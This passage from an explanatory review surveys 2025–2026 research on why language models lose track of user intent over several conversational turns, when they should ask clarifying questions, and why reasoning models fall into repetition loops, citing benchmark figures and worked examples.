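where the sum runs over all the things the user might want. The first factor is the model's ability to carry out a known request, which they treat as stable. The second is its ability to work out the request from the conversation. When the user has left something out, the model falls back on what an average user would want. Liu and colleagues conclude that neither larger models nor better training can close the gap alone, because the missing information is not in the context.

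One remedy puts a second model, a mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator rewrites the conversation as one complete request, which the assistant then answers. It follows a short set of rules that another model derived by comparing failed conversations with successful single-message versions of the same tasks. Averaged over four tasks, the mediator raised GPT-5.2's score from 48.5% to 72.6% and the score of the reasoning version of DeepSeek V3.2 from 60.8% to 81.9%. Both models score above 90% when given complete requests. For GPT-4o-mini, the mediator added 20 points, while a memory system that retrieved facts from earlier turns added three.

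The remedy works better than the theory behind it. Missing information explains a wrong answer at the start of the snowball conversation, when nobody has mentioned melting, but not one at the end. By then the user has supplied every piece, and the bulleted lists show that the pieces are enough. One of the mediator's rules is to collect the user's facts while "ignoring AI responses and speculative examples". The assistant then receives a request without its own earlier attempts, which should help whichever account is right.

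### Evidence that separates the two accounts

If a model's score drops because its earlier replies mislead it, deleting them should restore the score. If it drops because the model has misunderstood the user, adding a correct statement of what the user wants should restore it, even with the old replies still there. If the model can state the request correctly but still answers wrongly, misunderstanding is not the cause.

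In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took nearly 3,000 finished conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. Spreading the requests over several turns had lowered the models' scores by between 0.137 and 0.224, so deleting the replies recovered only a small part of that loss.

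That average combines large effects in opposite directions. Scores on tool-calling tasks rose by 0.223, while scores on code fell by 0.133, presumably because an earlier draft of a program is useful to build on. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, deletion corrected 50.9% of the failures and turned 14.7% of the successes into failures. Some of those answers would have changed on a rerun even without deletion. When Li and colleagues repeated a set of edits to single replies, only 71.7% of the edits had the same kind of effect all three times, even at temperature zero.

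In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), GPT-5.5 correctly answered 80% of a set of database questions when each came in one message, but only 65% when the user first asked for something related and then switched. Correctly restating the current request at every turn raised the score to 75%, so losing track of the request accounts for most of the loss. The remaining gap is only five questions and could be due to chance.

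During arithmetic conversations, they also asked GPT-5.1 what the user currently wanted. It was right 98% of the time after the user had added two facts, 96% after two corrections, and 82% after two changes of task. Its final answers were correct 97.0%, 96.5% and 87.0% of the time, respectively.

Misreading the user therefore causes failures when the user changes direction, but GPT-5.1 nearly always identifies what the user wants when the user only adds facts, at least in arithmetic. Liu and colleagues designed their account to explain this second kind of conversation, which it explains least well.

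### A suggestion the user takes back

People also consider a change and then drop it. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Intent-Eval, a test built around such moments. In one task, a chef buys four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound, and the user asks for the total cost, which is $300. In one version, the user suggests two bags instead of four, then says to ignore the change, so the answer is still $300. In another, the user accepts the change and the answer becomes $150. A third version adds two questions about the number of bags without proposing a change.

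The table gives averages for eight models on 414 tasks in arithmetic, code, databases and tool calling. The models range from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.

| How the user gives the task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 91.7% |
| Over several turns | 55.4% |
| Over several turns, with two extra questions | 51.0% |
| Over several turns, with a change the user accepts | 49.9% |
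| Over several turns, with a change the user rejects | 47.4% |

A rejected proposal lowers accuracy by eight points, on top of the loss from spreading the task over several turns. Two questions that change nothing lower it by more than half as much, so part of the damage comes from extra talk of any kind. The confusion also occurs within a single message, where proposing and rejecting a change lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 84.2%.

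When a user suggests an idea and then withdraws it, the model's wrong answers often still contain that idea. In one task, Jairus earns 80 cents per job, Jenny earns 50 cents, and each does 20 jobs, so Jairus earns $6 more. The user suggested 90 cents for Jairus and withdrew it, but GPT-5.6 Luna used 90 cents and answered $8. Among questions answered correctly without the suggestion but incorrectly with it, 59.6% of the incorrect answers contained the withdrawn idea. This figure overstates how often a model acted on the idea, because it includes answers that only mention it in an explanation.

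Models become less accurate as the user suggests and rejects more changes. In a test with four models, accuracy fell by about 21 points after the user had suggested and rejected four changes in a row, compared with eight points after four rounds of neutral questions.

Some recent models lose little accuracy when a coding task is spread over several turns. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96% with the whole task in one message and 93% over several turns, and DeepSeek V4 Flash went from 98% to 95%. Neither fell below 85% in any multi-turn version. Chen and colleagues suggest that progress in conversational coding may be the reason. The proposed change in these tasks was also mild, only renaming the function. Claude Sonnet 5, another strong model, was less steady, scoring 88% over several turns but only 58% once the user had asked two neutral questions.

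### How much of the drop comes from the test

Intent-Eval's apparent confirmation of the 2025 result with newer models is not fully independent, because Chen and colleagues adapted all 414 tasks from Laban and colleagues' collection and used the same kind of simulated user. Liu and colleagues and Li and colleagues also worked with that collection, so a flaw in it would affect all of these studies.

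The database scores over several turns are somewhat suspect because they are so similar across models. Seven of the eight models in Intent-Eval scored between 86% and 99% with the whole task in one message, but between 36% and 43% over several turns. Five of those seven, strong and weak, answered either 45 or 46 of the 107 questions correctly over several turns. If the loss came from each model's own mistakes, one would expect more variation. Liu and colleagues noticed a similar uniformity in the original results and attributed it to a shared picture of the average user, but a limit built into the test could produce the same pattern.

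Mistakes by the simulated users are unlikely to explain why models lose track of what the user wants. Chen and colleagues checked 2,317 messages that were meant to convey part of a task, and 98.6% did.

The conversations are also solvable. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) retrained Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, and its score on the database conversations rose from 38.5% to 82.2%. The retraining included a short phase on examples in the required answer format, so some of the original failures may have been queries in a format the checker rejected. Losing track of the format is also a failure, but a different one from losing track of what the user wants to know.

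Surprisingly, the weakest model did best at tool calling over several turns in Intent-Eval. Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.8%, compared with 41.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna. In the 2025 experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97.8% to 36.3% on tool-calling tasks, while Llama 3.3 70B fell only from 95.0% to 71.0%.

One possible reason is that these tasks call for several actions at once. In one task, the user wants the areas of three triangular gardens. A model that calculates each area as the measurements arrive has done what the user asked, but its last reply contains only one calculation, and Intent-Eval scores only the last reply. This would also explain why Li and colleagues saw such a large gain on tool calling when they deleted the earlier replies, since the model would then have no record of its earlier calculations and would do all three in the last reply. The published scores are consistent with this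 explanation but don't prove it.

Tack and colleagues provide a partial check, because they built their own conversations, scripted the user's messages and took all but the arithmetic problems from other benchmarks. When the user only added facts, in two further messages, GPT-5.5's score fell from 99% to 96% in arithmetic, from 80% to 76% on database questions, from 86% to 80% on software repairs and from 65% to 46% on web research. Its web research score was higher, at 57%, when the user also made corrections and switched tasks, so chance may explain part of the drop to 46%.

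These conversations were shorter than most of the earlier ones, and the models were newer. Even so, the losses on arithmetic and database tasks are so much smaller that the main figures from 2025 and 2026 should not serve as estimates for current models in general. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that search documents before they answer. It also found that performance fell over several turns, but at least one model did nearly as well as it had with a single message.

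### Simulated users and real ones

According to *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), real users state about 56% of what they want in the first message, rather than one fact per message, and later repeat an average of 38.8% of their subgoals. Both habits should help models keep track of what users want, since fewer facts arrive late and repetition recovers part of the lost performance. Laban and colleagues' simulated user reveals each piece of information only once.

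In other respects, the simulated user is too easy to deal with. It never changes its mind or gives up, and it always supplies all the information eventually. Laban and colleagues therefore expect real conversations to go worse. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) partly supports this expectation. It replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user with a model trained to write as people do, and the assistants' scores on the same tasks fell.

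Researchers disagree about how far to trust simulated users. *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that they can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) calls them unreliable proxies and reports polite phrases in 39.2% of simulated users' messages, compared with 19.9% of human users' messages. Politeness probably has little effect on whether a model keeps track of the facts a user gives. The order in which those facts arrive, and how often the user repeats them, should matter much more.

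The best evidence from real use comes from *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026), which examined 1,875 conversations with a large Chinese chatbot. The conversations came from a pool already filtered for likely problems, and 1,354 had a substantial one. In 47.5% of those, the model had made one of six types of error in following the conversation, such as forgetting an early constraint or using a value that the user had since changed. These failures do occur in ordinary use, but the study cannot show how often because its sample was selected for suspected failures.

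Ye and colleagues then wrote 209 test conversations of 12 to 76 turns based on those errors. In one, the user mentions cat hair on the couch and, dozens of turns later, asks for flowers for the home. A response that suggests lilies fails because they are toxic to cats. GPT-5.5, the best of 22 model configurations, met every requirement in 41.1% of its responses. Ye and colleagues chose the 209 conversations from 1,340 candidates partly for their difficulty, so models should do better in everyday conversations.

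This evidence is no substitute for a direct comparison in which people give the same tasks either in one message or over several. In the closest experiment with human partners, GPT-5.2 described baskets to people and accuracy fell from round to round, but the model ran without reasoning and had no list of requirements to gather.

### Training, rewriting and starting again

Chen, Wu and Leskovec train the model in two stages. In the first, the model learns from example conversations to wait or ask for a missing fact while the request is incomplete. In the second, one copy of the model receives all the pieces of the request in a single message and another receives them over several turns. Training pushes the multi-turn copy's token probabilities for the final answer toward those of the single-message copy.

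Llama 3.1 8B's score on arithmetic over several turns rose from 44.7% to 71.7%, matching its score when the whole problem came in one message. The first stage alone raised it to just 55.6%, so answering too early was only part of the problem. Five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92% to 100% of their single-message scores. Prompts telling models to wait helped far less.

This result contradicts Liu and colleagues' claim that better training alone cannot close the gap, since the trained models received no extra information about the user. But it comes from small models and cooperative simulated users, and the training and test problems came from the same source. The smallest model also lost 7.6 points on requests that listed all the pieces in one message.

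Chen and colleagues adapted the method for users who change their minds by training the model toward the answer that fits the user's final decision. Across four models, average accuracy on Intent-Eval rose from 40.3% to 51.1%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same conversations reached 47.4%. For rejected proposals, the new method did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, and Qwen3-8B's arithmetic accuracy in those conversations fell from 37.9% to 23.3%.

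Software can also reorganize the conversation without retraining the model. *SeDT* (Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues, 2026) scores each earlier message for relevance and shows the model the labeled messages before its final answer. This improved results in all nine combinations of three older models and three tasks, by up to 37.7%. The labels are questionable, however, because in the worked example the method marks the user's actual question as "uncertain". Some of the gain may come simply from gathering the user's messages in one place, as Liu and colleagues' mediator does.

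A user can do the same by hand. Laban and colleagues recommend asking the model to consolidate everything the user has said, then starting a new conversation with the result. The user should read that summary first, since it may include rejected ideas along with current ones. The professor would start the new conversation with one message that mentions the surgical residency and the student's work on the wards, and leaves out the old letter. For a half-finished program, it is probably better to include the latest draft, since the models in Li and colleagues' study wrote worse code without access to their earlier work.

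## Why models guess when they could ask

Asking about the letter's purpose before the first draft would have saved the professor from starting again. To do that, a model has to notice that the request doesn't give the purpose, judge that the answer is worth the professor's time, and choose that question over others, such as how long the letter should be. Models fall short at each step. Getting better at noticing missing information has limited benefit on its own, because a model can still ask about the wrong thing or use the answer poorly.

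### Disagreement between samples

Sharpton and colleagues' test is to run a prompt several times and see whether the answers disagree. For code, software can automate this by running the sampled programs on the same test inputs and grouping those that return the same outputs. If there are two or more groups, the model has probably read the request in more than one way, and the user can be asked about the difference.

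This method gives no warning when all the programs behave alike. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (July 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B on 378 short Python tasks whose descriptions had been made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. All the programs behaved alike on 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of flaw. One task, which was already ambiguous in the original collection, asks for the largest value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. The models always returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's tests required the largest whole number.

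GPT-4.1-mini's ten programs were all equivalent on about half of the ambiguous tasks, and in nearly half of those cases they were all wrong. When the task descriptions were contradictory, nearly nine in ten of the unanimous answers were wrong.

Taking more samples helps find a second reading, but slowly. If a model would choose that reading in a quarter of its attempts, ten samples miss it about 6% of the time (0.75^10). If it would choose it once in 100 attempts, about 300 samples are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it (log 0.05 / log 0.99). That many samples would raise the cost of running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all 378 tasks from $1.30 to about $391. If the model never chooses the second reading, more samples won't reveal it.

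The method also limits the model's questions to differences between its own programs. If two wrong programs differed only in how they handled an empty list, the model would ask about empty lists and miss the larger error. In simulated conversations, GPT-4.1-mini asked a question whenever its programs disagreed, and another model that knew the intended program replied. Success on the ambiguous tasks rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, compared with 75.8% for the original descriptions. By the end, the programs agreed on every task, but on the remaining 48.7% they agreed on a wrong answer.

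### Signals inside the model

A model's internal activations may indicate that a prompt lacks necessary information even when the model's answer doesn't. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal in six open-weight models. They trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's activations at the end of a prompt to estimate whether the prompt contains enough information to answer.

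The probes worked well on single questions. When trained on one set of math problems and tested on another, they ranked a problem with a missing quantity above a solvable one 77% to 97% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In conversations, however, the same kind of probe usually indicated one or two turns too early that the user had said enough. Probes trained on conversations did much better, but no better than a classifier that used only the words in the user's messages.

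Kamiński and colleagues then made the model ask the user for the most important missing fact whenever a conversation probe signaled a gap. Information really was missing for 74% to 88% of these questions, compared with 54% to 58% of questions asked at random moments. The table shows how many of 423 conversations ended with a correct result.

| What the model does | Qwen3.5 9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
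|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers as usual | 76.4% | 59.8% | 50.6% | 81.1% |
| Asks at random moments | 51.0% | 53.7% | 30.0% | 58.4% |
| Asks when the probe signals a gap | 69.3% | 68.1% | 58.4% | 85.3% |
| Asks whenever information is missing | 72.1% | 68.1% | 66.0% | 86.1% |
| Restates all the user's messages before the final answer | 83.7% | 82.5% | 63.1% | 85.6% |

The probe helped Granite and Gemma, hurt Qwen and made no clear difference to Ministral. A perfect detector, in the fourth row, would have added at most eight points, so most of these fairly small models' remaining failures came from what they did with the answers. Restating what the user had said worked at least as well as the probe for every model.

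With the probe in use, conversations that contained a premature answer ended correctly about as often as those without one, because the models revised their answers when the remaining facts arrived. This fits poorly with Laban and colleagues' account, in which early answers do lasting damage.

### Spotting omitted text

Models are much better at detecting material that doesn't belong than material that is missing. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models complete poems, number sequences and code changes, each with a copy from which about 10% of the lines or numbers had been removed, and asked for the missing ones.

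The score, called F1, drops when a model fails to list a missing line or lists a line that was never missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average, 71.2%, and no model scored above 40.0% on code. When Fu and colleagues inserted stray lines instead of removing any, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code.

One suggested explanation for why models miss omissions is that they work by relating tokens to one another, and a gap has no token to relate to. Consistent with this, scores rose by 35.7% on average when a placeholder marked each missing line. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. The difference between insertions and omissions is more informative, because the same models handled insertions much better.

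The professor's request is harder in one respect, because the model has no complete version to compare it with. A form with the headings "Applying for" and "Do not mention" can partly make up for that, because a heading left empty marks the gap much as the placeholder did. Fu and colleagues didn't test forms, but their result suggests that a visible blank should be easier for a model to detect than an omission in prose.

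### When a question is worth its cost

Noticing a gap is not enough reason to ask. A question is worth asking when the expected loss it avoids is greater than its cost:

p × L > c

Here p is the chance that the model will misread the request, L is the loss from a misreading, and c is the burden of asking. Suppose the assistant has a 30% chance of writing the wrong kind of letter, and fixing it would take the professor 30 minutes. The expected loss, pL, is 0.3 × 30 = 9 minutes. A question that is certain to prevent the mistake is worth asking if it takes less than nine minutes of the professor's time, including the interruption.

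The same rule can justify asking about an unlikely mistake. A 2% chance of booking the wrong nonrefundable $1,000 flight is an expected loss of $20, and confirming the date takes seconds. But models already meet many unstated requirements almost every time, so asking about those would waste the user's time. Questions also cause longer delays when the user is away. If someone leaves an agent to work overnight, a question at 11 p.m. can halt the work until morning.

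To apply the rule, a model needs a reasonable estimate of p, which is hard to get when detection is poor. If a model produces the same wrong program ten times, its outputs give no obvious sign that p is above zero.

Models also seem to have fixed habits about how long to keep asking. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on vague requests from a simulated user. In one example, the user wanted a toy excavator for a small child and said, "I need something to keep him busy". The models could ask questions for up to 15 turns before committing to a task. After each turn, in a separate conversation, they ranked 15 candidate tasks by how well each seemed to fit.

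The GPT-5.4 models committed to an answer after one to three turns on average in shopping, professional and command-line tasks. Qwen3.5 9B took six to nine. Across all 14 models, those that committed early in one area also did so in the others. When they committed, the models ranked the right task first in 22% of shopping requests, 28% of professional tasks and 32% of command-line tasks. A random choice would be right about 7% of the time. Dai and colleagues turned the models' reasoning off or to its lowest setting, so these figures probably understate what the models can do.

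More turns didn't guarantee a better result. Qwen3.5 9B was among the models that took the most turns before choosing a product, but it identified the right one only 15.8% of the time.

### Asking about the right thing

People seem to be better at this. Dai and colleagues had 50 people take the assistant's role for five products, with somewhat more concrete requests. They identified the right product 48.0% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the best model and about 25% for the median one. Fifty sessions are too few to be sure that people beat the best model, though they clearly beat the median one.

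Dai and colleagues then showed the models the conversations that people had conducted and asked them to choose the product. The median model's accuracy rose to 49.5%, about the same as the people's, so the models' weakness was in conducting the conversations rather than in drawing conclusions from them.

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) examined the content of models' questions more directly. Nine agents attempted 74 tasks in a web browser, such as comparing products or sending an email. GPT-5.6 Terra played 44 invented users, rewriting each task in the user's words and answering the agent's questions. Task completion fell from 68.9% with the original instructions to 44.1% with the rewritten ones.

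The agents rarely asked questions when they only had to find information. GPT-6 Astra asked at least one question in 23.0% of those runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. None of the other seven asked in more than 5%. On tasks that required an action, such as making a booking, GPT-6 Astra asked in 53.5% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 49.3%.

The nine agents asked 609 questions. Only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. GPT-6 Astra asked the most questions, 158, but only 15% of them were about a missing requirement, compared with 27% of the 122 from Opus 5.5 and 42% of the 65 from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

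If only 24% of questions address the gap, the professor's question is worth 0.24 × 9 minutes, or about two minutes. That still justifies a quick question, but not one that makes the professor stop work and search through old emails.

The 24% doesn't measure how many questions were useful. In many questions about stated requirements, the agent was confirming before it acted, and users had often asked to review the work first. Checking the recipient before sending an email is sensible even if the user has already named one. Asking about an omitted requirement also didn't guarantee that the agent would meet it. On information tasks, the agent did so in 10 of the 33 cases where it asked.

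### Forcing models to ask

One obvious remedy for models that ask too rarely is to require them to ask. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Ask Now, Use Later* with assistants that serve the same person for a long time. Their benchmark has 20 invented users with 284 standing preferences between them, such as avoiding crowded or loud events. The users never volunteer these preferences, so an assistant that doesn't ask may later accept an invitation to a noisy party while the user is offline.

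Eight models handled 15.0% to 23.7% of the later tasks correctly on their own, and 82.5% to 96.7% when told the relevant preference. Telling them they could ask about lasting preferences made little difference, and six of the eight still asked about them in at most about one session in seven.

When Wu and colleagues required a question in every session, seven of the eight models complied almost every time, but only 6.0% to 10.4% of their questions uncovered one of the hidden preferences. When the models were only invited to ask, four asked at least a modest number of questions, and 10.1% to 22.4% of those uncovered a preference. Requiring questions therefore produced more of them but did not make them more likely to uncover a preference. The best result on later tasks in either condition was only 11.9 points above that model's starting level.

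This is a particularly hard version of the problem. Wu and colleagues wrote the earlier sessions without referring to the hidden preferences, so even a thoughtful assistant would have had to guess which of a person's many preferences might matter later. An assistant asking about the letter in front of the professor has far fewer possibilities to consider.

Li and colleagues found no benefit on current tasks from requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. The completion rate for users' requests went from 43.4% to 42.1%, a difference small enough to be chance, and the average number of steps rose from 28 to 38.

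### Rewarding useful questions

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, argue that models guess partly because their training teaches them to answer, with little guidance on when a question would help. Training that rewards well-written questions doesn't solve this, since a polite, fluent question can still leave the model knowing nothing new. Their alternative is to reward a question according to how much the reply helps the model predict what the user wants:

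R = (1/n) × [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)]

G is a written statement of the user's goal, n is its length in tokens, x is the conversation so far, Q is the question and A is the reply. If the reply raises the typical probability of each token in the goal from 0.20 to 0.25, the reward is ln(0.25/0.20), or about 0.22. The reward is zero if the reply leaves these probabilities unchanged or if the model doesn't ask a question.

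If the simulated user reveals the whole goal when asked "Can you tell me more?", the model learns to ask that. Deng and colleagues therefore used a simulated user that gave details only in response to specific, relevant questions.

Researchers trained a small helper model, Qwen3 1.7B, to question simulated retail customers on behalf of another agent, then tested it on new retail tasks and on airline tasks, which it had not seen in training. The agent succeeded on 15.4% of tasks without a helper and 14.9% with an untrained one, which intervened 4.2 times per task. With the trained helper, the success rate rose to 17.8% and interventions fell to 1.3 per task. With a helper rewarded for the apparent quality of its questions, the success rate was 13.2%, lower than with no helper.

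The gain is small, and most tasks still failed. The comparison between the two rewards is more interesting, because how good a question looked turned out to be a poor guide to how much it helped. The formula also doesn't count the user's time, so training favors asking any question that helps even slightly over not asking.

Dai and colleagues also had some success with reinforcement learning. It raised the rate at which Qwen3.5 9B identified the right product from 15.2% to 23.6%, and it cut the share of conversations in which the model was confidently wrong from 53.0% to 18.8%. The model improved mainly at recognizing when it still couldn't identify the product.

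### How timing affects the value of an answer

A model can ask a good question too late for the answer to help. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed one piece of information from agents' tasks and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the full task normally takes. The agents couldn't ask questions, so the results measure only the value of the answer. The table shows, for two sets of tasks, the share of cases in which the agent succeeded at least once in three attempts.

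| Tasks and missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Supplied from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using online tools: goal | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Using online tools: source of data | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Repairing code: goal | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Repairing code: source of data | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| Repairing code: constraint | 56% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

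On the tool tasks, learning the goal after 10% of the work was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but by the halfway point most of the benefit was gone. Gulati and colleagues explain this with a simple model. If V is the value of an answer at the start and C is the share of the actions so far that depended on the missing information, a later answer is worth at most V × (1 − C). If the professor's question was worth nine minutes at the start, it would be worth at most four and a half minutes once half of the agent's actions rested on a wrong guess.

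That limit applies only if the agent can't undo its work. A programmer can rewrite a function, and the code repairs benefited from answers even at the 90% point. Gulati and colleagues say in their summary that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none, but their code results contradict this. Each row covers only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so small differences between columns mean little, but the advantage of learning goals early on the tool tasks is large enough to take seriously.

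When models could choose when to ask, they didn't ask early. Each model was tested in 100 office-style sessions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of them, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average 50% of the way through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may behave differently, but users can tell any agent to confirm the goal before its first action.

### The case against more questions

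Every question interrupts the user, who may not know the answer. The researchers who used DR Tulu often lacked the technical term that would have made their question precise, so asking them for it wouldn't have helped. Kamiński and colleagues also tested a user who kept to a script and couldn't answer questions. The probe's success rate with this user was 10 points lower for Qwen and 19 points lower for Granite. Huang and colleagues estimated how many AM-Bench failures could be repaired by asking questions, but their estimate assumes that the user supplies everything that was missing.

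Many failures would remain even if users gave complete answers to a model's questions. Li and colleagues examined 1,230 runs in which an agent scored lower on the user's version of a task than on the original. In 59.9% of them, the main cause was that the agent attempted something the user had mentioned but got it wrong. Only 17.1% lost points solely because of requirements the user had not mentioned.

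A user's answer to a clarifying question can also make the result worse. When Li and colleagues forced GPT-6 Astra to ask questions about action tasks with complete instructions, completion fell from 58.3% to 47.2%. The simulated users had replied with conditions that were not in the task. In another case, an agent asked which year the user meant, and all four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, though the website had data only for 2024. All four runs failed, but the agent succeeded on the original request, which prompted no question.

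This is weaker evidence against questioning real people, because 78% of the simulated users' answers added details that were absent from the task, while the scoring still followed the original instructions. A real traveler knows the year of the trip, and a new condition from a real user is part of what that user wants. Simulated users can also make questions look more useful than they are, which Deng and colleagues' strict version was designed to prevent. The 11-point drop came from only 36 tasks, of which five went from success to failure and one went from failure to success.

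### Stating an assumption and going on

A model can avoid the interruption by guessing and saying so. The letter might arrive with a note above it: "I assumed this is for a surgical residency." If the professor sees at once that this is wrong, getting a corrected letter may take one minute of attention instead of 30. The expected loss falls from nine minutes to 0.3 × 1 minute, or 18 seconds, which is probably less time than answering a question first would take.

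Acting on a stated assumption works best when the result is quick to produce and easy to replace. It works badly for payments and emails, because the user reads the assumption after the money or message has been sent. An agent can often do the reversible part, state its assumptions and stop before the final step. One of Li and colleagues' simulated users wanted to confirm a fixed price before a job offer went out. MiniMax M3 prepared the offer and left it unsent. The benchmark's automatic check counted this as a failure, but the simulated user gave it five out of five.

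A model can state an assumption only if it has identified it. The programs that all returned the largest number would probably have come without a note about whole numbers, because none of the model's samples suggested another reading. The user can ask for a list of the assumptions that would change the result if wrong, but the list may omit the one that matters.

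## Repetition within an answer and sameness across answers

People who complain that a model repeats itself may mean either loops or sameness. In a loop, the model writes the same line or takes the same step again and again within one answer, sometimes until it reaches the length limit. Sameness is close similarity between answers that models produced separately. For example, ten professors who each type "Write a reference letter for my student" might get letters that open with the same sentence and praise the same virtues, even if no letter repeats anything within itself. Loops and sameness have different causes, and most fixes for one do little to reduce the other.

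### How a loop starts

Looping became less common as models grew and their training data improved, then returned with reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave nine open reasoning models problems from AIME, a high-school mathematics contest. They counted an answer as looping if the same 30 consecutive words or word pieces appeared in it at least 20 times. The table shows how often six of the models looped at temperature zero, where a model always takes the most probable token.

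| Model | Answers that looped |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Qwen 1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Qwen 7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Qwen 32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

The two OpenThinker3 models learned to reason from text that QwQ-32B wrote. A model that learned this text perfectly would loop about as rarely as QwQ-32B, so Pipis and colleagues consider learning errors a key cause of loops.

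Most of the models looped more on difficult problems. OpenThinker3 1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to 20 hard problems and 13% of its answers to 20 easy ones. The Phi-4 reasoning models often looped after solving a problem, repeating that they were about to give the answer in plain text. They therefore looped more on the easy problems, which they solved more often.

To see how a learning error becomes a loop, suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher takes the next useful step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. Restating is easy to learn because it looks much the same in every proof. The useful step differs from problem to problem, and the student can't tell which of five candidates this problem calls for. Pipis and colleagues prove that a student in this position fits its training data best by giving the easy step its full probability, p, and dividing the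 rest equally among the n candidates:

- easy step: p = 0.3
- each candidate: (1 − p)/n = 0.7/5 = 0.14

The student gives the five candidates a combined probability of 70%, the same as the teacher gives the useful step. At temperature zero, though, the student always takes the single most probable step, which is now the restatement. Restating a fact doesn't advance the proof, so the student faces the same choice and restates the fact again. Even three candidates would be enough to cause this, since each would get only about 23%.

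A higher temperature stops the student from looping but does not fix the lack of knowledge that caused the loop. With these numbers, the chance of restating the fact is about 90% at T = 0.2, 48% at T = 0.5 and 30% at T = 1. The student therefore restates it about nine times for every attempt to move on at T = 0.2, and less than once at T = 0.5. Even at T = 1, it takes the correct step only 14% of the time, compared with 70% for the teacher.

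Pipis and colleagues measured this drawback in a small model they trained to navigate diagrams in which only one of five branches led to the goal. When the training examples included some wrong turns, the model reached the goal in about 72% of runs at a temperature of 1 and took 67 steps on average. A perfect learner would almost always have succeeded, in about 25 steps.

Something similar seems to happen in real answers. In one AIME problem, 12 letters form six two-letter words, and the task is to find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. OpenThinker3 1.5B counted the possible pairings, then kept repeating that each word consists of two letters in alphabetical order, without getting further. Pipis and colleagues took the text up to the final loop and had this student model and its teacher each continue it 50 times at T = 0.7. GPT-5, as judge, found a useful insight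 in 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's.

Loops can also repeat a whole line of reasoning. Asked to count eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, the same model reached a contradiction, started again, and then repeated the same mistake and contradiction several more times. In a version of the diagram task where all branches were equally good to try, the small model came to favor some branches slightly and kept favoring them on later visits. At temperature zero it reached the goal in only 44% of runs because it kept returning to the same branches. At higher temperatures it succeeded about 99% of the time, and at T = 1 its paths were about as short as a perfect learner's. Raising the temperature therefore works well when the underlying error is small, but it is a poor remedy when the model hasn't learned what to do next.

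### How a loop keeps going

Language models become more likely to repeat words the more times those words have already appeared in a row. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, gave 11 open models sentences and structured lines repeated up to 200 times and calculated the probability of each next token. The odds of continuing the repetition rose steeply over the first few copies and, in most models, kept rising slowly after that.

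A small amount of looping text in the training data may be enough to teach a model to loop. When Pipis and colleagues made one in every thousand training examples a pure loop, their small model behaved almost normally at first, but if it began to loop, it was nearly certain to continue.

Whether the model can still escape the loop depends on how the software draws each token. Pure sampling draws each token with the probability the model assigned to it. A common alternative, top-p sampling, keeps only the most probable tokens, just enough for their combined probability to reach a threshold, often 0.9 or 0.95. This prevents the model from drawing absurd tokens, but in a loop it can also discard every token that would end the repetition. Chen and Wang prove that, for any threshold above one half, top-p sampling leaves the loop's next token as the only choice exactly when its probability reaches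 the threshold. They call such a position locked.

Consider a loop of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.99. The chance of completing one more copy is

Q = 0.99^10 ≈ 0.904,

and if Q stays the same, the average number of further copies is

Q/(1 − Q) ≈ 9.5.

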